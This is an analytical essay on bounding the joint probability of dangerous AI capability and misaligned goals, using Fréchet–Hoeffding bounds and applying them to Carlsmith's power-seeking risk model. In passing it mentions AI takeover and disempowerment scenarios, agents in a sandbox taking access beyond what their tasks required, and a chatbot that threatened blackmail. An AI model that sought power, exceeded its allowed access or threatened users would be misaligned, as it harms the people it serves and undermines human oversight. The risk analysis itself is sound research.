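# Bounding the joint probability of dangerous AI capability and misaligned goals when their dependence is unknown

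## Why two separate probabilities do not fix the joint probability

In research on AI risk, loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term this way, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same definition. People often estimate the probability of such an outcome with a product model, which splits it into steps, puts a probability on each step and multiplies them. Most of these models include two steps: someone builds AI capable enough to cause the outcome, and that AI has goals its developers did not intend. The chance that both happen is their joint probability. It depends on how the two steps are related as well as on how likely each is on its own, and nobody has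 measured that relationship for the systems that matter.

The capability event, C, is that by a stated date developers build AI systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The misalignment event, M, is that the most advanced AI systems of that time have goals that conflict with what their developers intend, in ways that matter for catastrophe. C concerns ability, such as the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures, while M concerns what the systems would use that ability for, which the technical literature usually calls "propensity".

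### Why the estimates need both events

A highly capable system with the goals its developers intended is not a loss-of-control problem for those developers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) state that robustly pursuing its developers' objectives is sufficient for a system to stay controllable. It is not a necessary condition, because strong enough safety measures might also control an unaligned system. A system that pursues its developers' objectives can still do great harm if its developers or users want harm done, but that is a different route to catastrophe and has different remedies.

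A misaligned system without much ability is mostly a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended that output, so the chatbot counts as misaligned in the report's sense, but it was not capable of taking control of anything. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), who test AI agents for power-seeking in *SysAdmin*, state that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

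The joint event is not the same as a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third factor, a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead adds the system's ability to keep up its behaviour despite monitoring. A catastrophe can also happen without M. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have the capabilities and access to cause loss of control once a catalyst occurs. Misalignment is one possible catalyst, and an ordinary malfunction in a well-aligned system is another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. P(C and M) is therefore one part of a risk estimate,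 but it is the part on which the standard takeover story depends.

### The two-by-two table

The probability of C is p, the probability of M is q, and the probability that both happen is x. Every possible future falls into one of four cells, depending on whether C happens and whether M happens.

| | M: misaligned | Not M: aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C: dangerously capable** | x | p − x | p |
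| **Not C: not dangerously capable** | q − x | 1 − p − q + x | 1 − p |
| **Total** | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The top row must add up to p, so if the probability that a system is both capable and misaligned is x, the probability that it is capable and aligned is p − x. The left column must add up to q, so the probability that it is weak and misaligned is q − x. All four cells must add up to 1, so the probability that it is weak and aligned is 1 − p − q + x.

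The totals p and q in the margins of the table are called marginal probabilities. Each is the probability of one event taken alone. The joint probability is the single cell x. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, which in the table is a fraction of a row or column total. For instance, P(M given C) is x/p, the fraction of the top row in which the systems are misaligned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives this ratio as the usual definition, provided that p is greater than zero.

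C and M are independent when x = pq. Dividing both sides by p gives P(M given C) = q, so learning that dangerously capable AI exists would not change the probability of misalignment. If x is larger than pq, the dependence is positive, and learning that such AI exists would raise that probability. If x is smaller than pq, the dependence is negative.

Suppose the probability of dangerous capability is p = 0.65 and the probability of misalignment is q = 0.40, two figures borrowed from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The three tables below illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. All three use these values of p and q.

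| | Negative dependence | Independence | Positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and misaligned (x) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Capable and aligned | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Weak and misaligned | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Weak and aligned | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| P(M given C) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| P(M given not C) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The joint probability in the right-hand column is 3.6 times the one in the left-hand column. Three people could hold these three views and still agree on how likely C is and how likely M is. The person on the left might think that misaligned goals are a defect of crude systems, and that nobody will reach dangerous capability without first learning to instil goals reliably. The person on the right might think that more capable systems are harder to understand and therefore harder to align. Both views are consistent with p = 0.65 and q = 0.40.

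The two probabilities don't fix the joint probability because the table has four unknown cells and only three constraints: the cells sum to 1, the top row sums to p, and the left column sums to q. Filling in the table takes one more number, x. TU Berlin's *Joint PMFs and PDFs*, a university text, lists the belief that marginals determine the joint distribution as a common mistake, since infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals. The textbook chapter *Joint distributions* illustrates this with two tables for a dice problem that have identical totals but different entries. It also notes an exception, that the marginals are enough if independence is already known. x is still limited because no cell can be negative, and these limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

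### The chain rule and the product of marginals

Multiplying the ratio x/p by p gives the chain rule:

P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M given C)

This formula is always exact because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it assumes nothing about AI. The joint probability also equals P(M) × P(C given M). In the positive-dependence table, 0.65 × 0.554 and 0.40 × 0.90 both come to 0.36.

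The similar expression P(C) × P(M) uses the marginal probability of misalignment instead of the conditional one. The two probabilities are equal only if capability and misalignment are independent. For p = 0.65 and q = 0.40, the product of the marginals is 0.26 whatever the value of x. That is too low by more than a quarter if the positive-dependence table is right, and 2.6 times the true value if the negative-dependence table is right. Anyone who multiplies a capability forecast from one source by a general estimate of misalignment from another has assumed independence, whether or not they meant to.

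Carlsmith avoids this mistake by stating each premise after the first as conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying the figures is a proper use of the chain rule. The 40% is already conditional on powerful AI systems being feasible and on there being strong incentives to build them. Using 0.40 as the marginal q, as in the tables above, deliberately changes its meaning to show what would follow if it were unconditional.

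The chain rule needs an accurate conditional probability, which people may be bad at estimating. To judge P(M given C), a forecaster has to imagine a world with dangerously capable AI, work out what else would probably be true there, and then estimate the chance of misalignment. Carlsmith warns that this kind of updating may be difficult, so premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". A forecaster who skips it will report something close to q and label it a conditional probability. The condition does affect the estimate. In an appendix, Carlsmith drops the assumption of strong incentives and lowers the probability of the misalignment premise from 40% to 35%, reasoning that misaligned systems would less easily look attractive to deploy without such incentives.

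### Two meanings of "correlated"

The claim that capability and misalignment are correlated can be about AI models that already exist. A researcher can check it by scoring the same models on capability and misbehaviour and seeing whether the scores move together. Azarm and colleagues measured misbehaviour. They had seven frontier models act as system administrators on a sandboxed Linux machine, ran 2,800 tasks, and counted how often each model took access or resources beyond what the task required. After correction for errors by the automated judges, the models' rates ranged from 0 to about 5 percent. Combining these frequencies with capability scores for the same models would give a correlation across seven data points.

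The same claim can also be about one person's credences (degrees of belief) in how the future will go. The p, q and x of a product model are credences. Carlsmith, for example, calls the inputs subjective credences and describes them as unstable. The future will happen only once, so there is no collection of futures to count. Philosophers of probability have long disagreed about whether single cases have probabilities at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frequentist Richard von Mises held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. Anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe by a certain year has already rejected that view, at least for credences.

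Frequencies can still inform credences, but only after someone chooses a reference class. A person's chance of dying this year depends on whether the class is all adults, non-smokers or male non-smokers. The class for the AI systems that would make C true could likewise be all language models, autonomous agents, or systems trained by methods that do not exist yet, and each class could have a different correlation.

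The two correlations can even have opposite signs. Suppose that, among today's models, the more capable ones misbehave less because developers spend more on safety training for their best products. A forecaster could accept this and still think M more likely given C. The forecaster might believe that in most futures where dangerous capability arrives by the stated date, it arrives quickly, leaving little time for alignment research. These views are consistent because the first correlation is across today's models, while the forecaster is comparing whole futures.

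Using measurements of existing models to set credences about the future therefore needs a separate argument, and the evidence is thin. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies covering eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They found no study whose results could be relied on to carry over to real deployment. They also declined to merge their findings into one judgment about loss of control as a whole, because "no validated model specifies how they combine". They rated the quality of evidence rather than estimating probabilities, but a forecaster who multiplies p by q also lacks a validated model of how the two combine.

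### What misalignment means if dangerous AI never arrives

There is a further problem with q itself. It is a total over both rows of the table:

q = p × P(M given C) + (1 − p) × P(M given not C)

The last term is the probability of misalignment in futures where nobody has built dangerously capable AI by the stated date. Much of the literature doesn't define misalignment for such futures. Carlsmith's premise is about how systems with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness would behave if deployed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, has a similar premise about "some capable AI systems". Neither premise covers a world with only weak systems.

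A calculation, again purely illustrative, shows how much this matters. With p held at 0.65 and P(M given C) at 0.40, the chain rule fixes the joint probability at 0.26. If r is P(M given not C), then q = 0.26 + 0.35r.

One could stipulate that M is false whenever C is false, since weak systems threaten no catastrophe. Then r = 0 and q = 0.26, and the positive dependence is as strong as possible purely by definition. Or one could apply a loose standard to weak systems and count any conflict with developers' intentions as misalignment, so that the threatening chatbot qualifies. Then r is close to 1 and q is about 0.61. P(M given C) is still 0.40, which is now well below q, so the dependence is negative. The probability of the dangerous combination is 0.26 either way. A claim that capability and misalignment are positively or negatively dependent is therefore ambiguous until the speaker explains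 what M means without C.

M seems most useful when read as a disposition, meaning that the most advanced systems of the time have goals that would matter for catastrophe in a system capable enough to act on them. Then r is an empirical quantity, and a marginal of q = 0.40 makes sense. If r is also 0.40, the events are independent; if r is 0.20, q is 0.33 and the dependence is positive. But the disposition is hard to verify. The training that would make a weak system dangerous could also change its goals, so examining the weak system may reveal little about the goals it would have after that training.

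Some forecasters can avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several authors, including Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, treat conditional probability as basic rather than deriving it from unconditional probabilities. A forecaster who thinks this way and has a considered value for P(M given C) can multiply it by p to get x, without needing q. With only p and an unconditional q, perhaps from different sources, a forecaster can at most work out which values of x the two numbers allow.

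## The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds

No cell of the two-by-two table can hold a negative probability, and that requirement alone limits x. Each cell contributes one condition:

- Capable and misaligned: x ≥ 0.
- Capable and aligned: p − x ≥ 0, so x ≤ p.
- Weak and misaligned: q − x ≥ 0, so x ≤ q.
- Weak and aligned: 1 − p − q + x ≥ 0, so x ≥ p + q − 1.

Together these conditions give the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, where max means the larger of two numbers and min the smaller:

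max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(p, q)

For p = 0.65 and q = 0.40, x lies between 0.05 and 0.40. The upper bound is 0.40 because two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens. For the lower bound, dangerous capability occurs in 65% of possible futures and misalignment in 40%. These add up to 105%, so at least 5% of futures must contain both.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a risk analysis report for Sandia National Laboratories, reaches the same result without a table. The probability that at least one of the events happens, p + q − x, cannot exceed 1, so x is at least p + q − 1. The upper bound follows from the chain rule, x = p × P(M given C). Since P(M given C) cannot exceed 1, x is at most p. Swapping the events shows that x is also at most q.

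The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with p and q. Putting any such value x in the table gives four non-negative cells that sum to 1, and the totals are still p and q. A forecaster who wants a narrower range has to add a premise about how capability and misalignment are related, even if only about the sign of the dependence.

### History

George Boole had the bounds on a joint probability in 1854, as Ferson and colleagues note, long before they were named after Fréchet and Hoeffding. He derived them for head counts, converted them to probabilities, and credited the lower bound to Augustus De Morgan. De Morgan had used it to argue that if most of the men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. If 60% have coats and 60% have waistcoats, at least 20% have both.

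According to Ferson and colleagues, the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935) that the bounds hold under every possible dependence and that no tighter ones exist without further information.

Wassily Hoeffding came to the subject through his doctoral research on correlation properties that do not change under any monotone rescaling of the variables. He reported this research in his first papers, from around 1940, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Whitt (1976), in *Bivariate Distributions with Given Marginals*, credits Hoeffding's 1940 work and a 1951 paper by Fréchet with introducing the joint distributions that have the lowest and highest correlation for given marginals. These papers concern whole distributions instead of single events, but "X is at most a" and "Y is at most b" are both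 events, so the bounds apply to them for every choice of a and b.

In a separate line of work in logic, Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 how to find such bounds by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity under constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the cells, which must be non-negative, sum to 1 and match whatever totals are known. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, notes that Hailperin's method covers any combination of finitely many events that "and", "or" and "not" can express. Two events give the four cells of the table above, and six events give 64. R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents a software function that does the calculation, so an analyst with a more complicated argument than "C and M" need not derive the bounds by hand.

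### How far the product can be from the truth

The three pairs of probabilities below are illustrative. The last column divides the highest possible joint probability by the product of the marginals.

| p | q | Lowest x | Product pq | Highest x | Highest x ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 |

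With two events at 90%, dependence hardly matters. With two unlikely events, the product can be too low by a factor of 20. The last column follows a simple rule. The product pq is the smaller probability times the larger one, and the highest possible x is the smaller probability alone. Dividing one by the other leaves

min(p, q) / pq = 1 / max(p, q)

Positive dependence can therefore raise the joint probability above the product of the marginals by at most a factor of one over the larger marginal. This factor is large only if both events are unlikely. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.01, it is about 1.05, even though misalignment is very unlikely.

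People who are nearly certain of dangerous capability can therefore mostly ignore the dependence problem. If p = 0.95 and q = 0.40, the joint probability is between 0.35 and 0.40 whatever the relationship, and the product is 0.38. The range is narrow because P(M given C) cannot be very different from q when C is almost sure to happen. Dependence matters most for people who multiply two small probabilities and get a reassuringly small number. Their product is also close to the optimistic end of the range. In the last row of the table, 0.0005 is a twentieth of the way from the lowest possible value to the highest.

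Whenever p and q add up to 1 or less, strong enough negative dependence can reduce the joint probability to zero.

In absolute terms, however, the bounds differ by the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, which is 0.35 for the pair 0.65 and 0.40. The difference is greatest when both probabilities are 0.5, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. For the pair 0.05 and 0.01, it is only 0.01. Whether the difference or the ratio is more useful depends on the decision. The ratio is the better guide if the harm is large enough that a probability of 1% calls for a different response from one of 0.05%.

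### The arrangements that reach the two ends

All possible futures can be represented as a line from 0 to 1, with length standing for probability. C covers the stretch from 0 to 0.65, M covers a stretch of length 0.40, and x is the length of their overlap. If M also starts at 0, it lies entirely inside C and the overlap is 0.40. If M runs from 0.60 to 1, they overlap only from 0.60 to 0.65, so the overlap is 0.05. Sliding M between these two positions produces every value in between. The overlap under independence is 0.26, which occurs when M runs from 0.39 to 0.79.

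Statisticians call the arrangement with the largest overlap comonotonic and the one with the smallest overlap countermonotonic. Two quantities are comonotonic if both rise with a single underlying quantity, and countermonotonic if one rises while the other falls. Suppose the line orders futures by the pace of AI progress, with the fastest on the left. In the comonotonic case, C happens in the fastest 65% of futures and M in the fastest 40%, so misalignment never occurs without dangerous capability. In the countermonotonic case, C still happens in the fastest 65%, but M happens in the slowest 40%. Every future then contains at least one of the two events, so the "weak and aligned" cell is empty.

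Ferson and colleagues use the plainer names "perfect" and "opposite" dependence, and they warn against confusing opposite dependence with mutual exclusivity. Two events with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.40 cannot be mutually exclusive, even under opposite dependence, because their probabilities sum to more than 1. Whether two events are mutually exclusive therefore depends on their marginal probabilities as well as on their dependence.

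The upper extreme, x = 0.40, requires that weak systems are never misaligned, and the lower extreme, x = 0.05, requires that they always are. Few people who see misalignment as a disposition that weak systems can also have would accept either assumption. Koike (2025), in *Robust risk evaluation of joint life insurance under dependence uncertainty*, calls the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds the best known but the widest, and cautions that the dependence needed to reach them may be unrealistic.

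That criticism is fair when the ends are treated as forecasts, but it does not make independence a safe default. Koike studies insurance on the lives of couples, where the two lifetimes are commonly assumed to be independent. That assumption can fail because couples share a lifestyle, may die in the same accident, and one partner sometimes dies of grief soon after the other. In engineering, Ferson and colleagues describe cases where an extreme is a better approximation than independence. Components from one vendor with the same repair history may fail almost together. If one of two redundant safety systems carries most of the load, it also takes most of the wear, so opposite dependence may better describe their joint failure. Independence gives one value in the range, and choosing it needs an argument as much as choosing any other value does.

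### More than two steps

Product models usually have more than two steps. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them happen lies between

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The lower bound comes from applying the two-event bound repeatedly. The probability that all n events happen is at least the probability that the first n − 1 happen, plus pₙ, minus 1. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the bounds this way for a wider class of statements, including conditional ones.

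A step's shortfall is the probability 1 − pᵢ that it does not happen. The lower bound equals 1 minus the sum of the shortfalls, or zero if that would be negative. The joint probability is lowest when each step fails in different futures from all the others, so each added step lowers the bound by its own shortfall until the bound reaches zero. With p = 0.65 and q = 0.40, the shortfalls are 0.35 and 0.60, and the lower bound is 0.05. Any third step with a probability of 0.95 or less brings the bound to zero.

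The upper bound is the probability of the least likely step. The comonotonic arrangement attains this bound because its steps are nested, so the least likely one happens only when all the others do. Adding a step therefore lowers the bound only if the new step is less likely than every step before it.

An illustrative chain in which every step has a probability of 0.90 shows the two effects:

| Steps | Lowest joint probability | Product | Highest joint probability |
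|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The product shrinks with each added step, while the upper bound stays at 0.90. Someone can therefore make a catastrophe look unlikely by splitting an argument into many probable steps and multiplying their unconditional probabilities. If the steps tend to be true together, most of that reduction comes from wrongly treating them as independent. Using the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each step conditional on the earlier ones, avoids this problem.

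Some arguments require only that a certain number of conditions hold, and for these comonotonicity is not always the worst case. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails with probability 0.10, and that a catastrophe requires at least two failures. The probability of catastrophe is 0.028 if the failures are independent and 0.10 if all three safeguards always fail together. But Salako's formula for "at least k out of n" events gives a maximum of 0.15, which is reached when the safeguards fail only in pairs and each of the three pairs fails 5% of the time. Because two failures are enough, spreading the same number of failures over pairs rather than triples produces more catastrophes.

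Negative dependence is also more complicated with three or more variables. If A moves opposite to B, and B opposite to C, then A and C move together, so three quantities cannot all be perfect opposites. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, report that statisticians agree on what extreme positive dependence means for any number of variables but have several competing notions of extreme negative dependence for more than two. *Joint Exclusivity* (2026) finds that both bounds are valid joint distributions for two variables and that problems with the lower one begin at three. These problems concern whole distributions. For yes-or-no events with fixed probabilities, some arrangement always reaches the lower bound, because the cases where an event doesn't occur can be spread over as many different futures as possible.

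### When the marginals are intervals

So far p and q have been exact numbers, but a forecaster may be willing to say only that p is between 0.5 and 0.8 and q is between 0.25 and 0.75. The bounds still work. Raising p or q never lowers either bound, so the lowest possible x comes from the two low ends and the highest from the two high ends:

| Assumption about dependence | Lowest x | Highest x |
|---|---|---|
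| Unknown | max(0, 0.5 + 0.25 − 1) = 0 | min(0.8, 0.75) = 0.75 |
| Independence | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 |

Calculations of this kind belong to probability bounds analysis, which Ferson and colleagues describe as a combination of interval arithmetic and classical probability theory. The method can also handle quantities whose whole distribution is uncertain, by enclosing the distribution between two curves. Unlike a probability distribution over p, an interval does not show which values inside it are more likely, so it takes less knowledge or confidence to write down.

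Ferson and colleagues give an example of two rare events, one with a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and the other between 0.00025 and 0.00035. If the events are independent, their joint probability is at most 0.000000875. With unknown dependence it can be as high as 0.00035, 400 times larger. The factor of 400 is again 1/max(p, q), calculated from the upper ends of the intervals as 1/0.0025.

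Interval arithmetic can give too wide a range when an uncertain quantity appears twice in a formula, because it can use the quantity's low end in one place and its high end in the other. If C and M are independent, the probability that at least one happens is p + q − pq. Evaluating this term by term with the intervals above gives 0.15 to 1.425, which is far too wide and includes impossible probabilities. Ferson and colleagues recommend the equivalent formula 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), in which p and q each appear only once. It gives the correct range, 0.625 to 0.95.

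Intervals for p and q also make it possible to compare uncertainty about the marginals with uncertainty about the dependence. In the example with p between 0.5 and 0.8, assuming independence still leaves a range 0.475 wide for the joint probability. Fixing the marginals at their midpoints, p = 0.65 and q = 0.50, and leaving the dependence unknown gives a range from 0.15 to 0.50, which is 0.35 wide. For a forecaster this unsure of p and q, better estimates of the marginals could be more useful than knowing how the two events are related. With narrower intervals, the dependence matters more. If p is between 0.60 and 0.70 and q is between 0.45 and 0.55, assuming independence leaves a range only 0.115 wide, while unknown dependence at the same midpoints still gives a range 0.35 wide.

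## How far the bounds move published catastrophe figures

Carlsmith's 2021 report remains the standard product model of AI catastrophe, although its numbers are dated. Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2070. His six premises concern what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

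| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
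| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the running example, premise 1 stands in for the capability event C and premise 3 for the misalignment event M. The figures for the other four premises multiply to 0.1976, so if the joint probability of capability and misalignment is x, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1976x. With x = 0.26, that is 5.1%.

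In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, which is still the latest figure in the report. The note gives no new numbers for the individual premises. Stronger dependence between capability and misalignment could not explain the increase alone, because even setting x to its upper bound of 0.40 gives a catastrophe probability of only 7.9%. At least one other input must have risen, possibly premise 5. In replies printed with Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Carlsmith mentions that he has considered revising premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage and worlds with full disempowerment may be more correlated than he had allowed. Doubling premise 5 from 40% to 80% would alone bring the product to 10.3%.

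### When the bounds apply

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them does not assume independence. His explanations suggest that he took the conditions into account when estimating. For premise 4, he writes that assuming premises 2 and 3 raises the probability "a lot", since developers would then probably be building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to deploy.

Carlsmith's figures imply strong dependence between two of his premises. He gives premise 3 a probability of 40% conditional on strong incentives, and 35% when he drops that condition. He puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%, so the probability of premise 3 without them must be 15%, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. This number is rough because Carlsmith rounds to the nearest 5%, but it would be 40% if the two premises were independent.

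The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds add nothing for someone who accepts these conditional figures. They matter if a forecaster called a figure conditional but estimated it without assuming the condition, or if someone multiplies numbers from different sources. The ranges below illustrate those cases and do not come from Carlsmith.

| Figures treated as marginals | Lowest | Product | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
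| None | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 and 3 (capability, misalignment) | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Premises 3 and 5 (misalignment, disempowerment) | 0% | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| Premises 3, 4 and 5 | 0% | 5.1% | 19.8% |
| All six | 0% | 5.1% | 40% |

If only the capability and misalignment figures are marginal probabilities, unknown dependence between them can raise Carlsmith's result by about half, to 7.9%, or cut it by four fifths, to 1.0%. This is the same as letting P(M given C) vary between 8% and 62%. The calculation holds the other four figures fixed, which is artificial. For instance, if capability and misalignment tend to occur together because developers are racing, the same race would probably make premises 4 and 5 more likely too. The range therefore reflects only the dependence between capability and misalignment, not the full effect of dependence among the premises.

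The range from 0% to 40% has the opposite problem, because it applies only if someone made a mistake that is hard to make in full. Premise 5 is about "this" power-seeking, so it cannot be true unless premise 4 is, and premise 4 requires someone to have deployed APS systems. Anyone who gave premise 5 an unconditional probability of 40% would already believe that AI has a 40% chance of disempowering humanity by 2070, and so would not report 5%.

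A partial failure to condition is more plausible, and it can still change the final estimate a lot. Suppose Carlsmith's figures for premises 2 to 5 are each ten percentage points too low because he did not fully imagine the earlier premises being true. The corrected product is then 10.4%, about twice the original.

Readers can also easily mix sources by accident. Carlsmith invites readers who disagree with his 65% to substitute their own forecast, and after five years of rapid progress many would now choose a higher number. Replacing it with 95% raises the product to 7.5%. But Carlsmith chose 40% for premise 3 while noting that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. A reader who expects APS systems by 2030 and keeps the 40% assumes that the difficulty of alignment does not depend on how soon the systems arrive.

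For that reader, the bounds on the catastrophe probability are 6.9% and 7.9%. This narrow range is valid only if 40% is the reader's own probability of misalignment. The bounds cover every way two events could be related, given one person's probabilities for each, but they do not correct a probability taken from someone who expects a different future.

### The reviewers' estimates

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked a group of reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, for rough subjective probabilities for the argument's claims, and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. Ten reviewers gave usable figures for at least the first five premises. The table compares the product of each reviewer's figures with the overall probability the reviewer stated, and adds the range that would follow if all the figures were marginals. All numbers are percentages.

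| Reviewer | Premises 1 to 6 | Product | Stated | Range if marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0–20 |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0–15 |
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44 | 65 | 25–75 |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11 | 12 | 0–50 |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30 | 30 | 0–65 |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9 | 9 | 0–50 |
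| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0–40 |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0–0.1 |
| Wallace | 10, 80, 30, 95, 75, none | 1.7 | 2 | 0–10 |
| Anonymous | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3 | 2 | 0–10 |

Nine of the ten products of the reviewers' premise probabilities are within a percentage point of the overall probability stated. The reviewers did not have to multiply, but most probably did, so their overall figures are not a separate check on whether they updated the later premises properly.

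The answers for premise 3 run from 0.1% to 80%. That is wider than the 8% to 62% that unknown dependence allows with Carlsmith's marginals. People who try to estimate the conditional probability directly disagree about it more than the bounds would require, even if they all agreed on p and q. (Whether reviewers who are high on one premise tend to be high on others is a separate matter, taken up with uncertain inputs.)

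Thorstad's estimate would be the most sensitive to a failure to condition. It contains two very small factors, 0.1% for misalignment and 0.5% for disempowerment, and the upper bound is about 4,500 times the product. If misaligned power-seeking turned out to be a serious problem, Thorstad would have been badly wrong about something, and the same error might well affect the 0.5%. A forecaster could already have accounted for this in the 0.5%, but only by imagining a world in which a claim they think is 99.9% likely to be false is true and judging what else would be different there.

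Kokotajlo is the exception to the pattern. His figures multiply to 44%, but he states a probability of 65%. That is within the range of 25% to 75%, so dependence among the premises could explain the gap if some of his figures were really marginals. Dependence between capability and misalignment alone could not explain it, because with p = 0.77, q = 0.75 and his other four figures fixed, the probability of catastrophe is between 39% and 57%. He would also have to have underestimated how strongly the later premises follow from the earlier ones.

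Catastrophes that do not satisfy all six premises could also fill the gap. Carlsmith's examples include someone accidentally deploying a misaligned system that does not look attractive to deploy, or building one out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives. These routes would have to supply about 21 percentage points, a third of Kokotajlo's total. If they still require APS systems, they can occur only in the 33% of futures where, by his estimates, premise 1 is true and a later premise is false. Nearly two thirds of those futures would have to end in catastrophe anyway. Someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo could accept that, but the later premises would then be a weak guide to which futures are safe.

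Other forecasters give these routes less weight. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two to his 5% for them. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post inviting comments on the report, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that these routes make up more than about half of the risk. Lifland puts the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, compared with 30% for the six premises.

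Kokotajlo may also have adjusted his final answer deliberately. In his review, he appeals to a minimal amount of deference to pessimists and raises the worry that multiplying many stages gives answers that are too low. The published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from each source.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes the fallacy as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage about 50% and concluded that Trump had a 2% chance.

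By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Multiplying Silver's figures for the last two gives 25%, but prediction markets gave Trump about 74%. Yudkowsky attributes the error mainly to a failure to condition on the earlier stages. Silver was probably imagining the last stages as they looked in 2015, rather than in a world where Trump had already passed the first four. Yudkowsky adds that knowing to condition on earlier stages does not solve the problem, because people update less on a hypothetical surprise than on a real one.

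He identifies two further errors. People overlook alternative routes, so they treat some optional stages as required. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the final stage. People also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can drive the product towards zero by adding stages.

The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that a low advance estimate might have been reasonable. The 74% reflected everything traders had learned by March, including polls and the state of the remaining field, and not only that Trump had passed four stages, so it is not quite the number Silver should have written down in 2015. Still, 25% and 74% are far apart, and it is hard to believe that four surprising wins should have left Silver's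 estimates for the last two stages unchanged.

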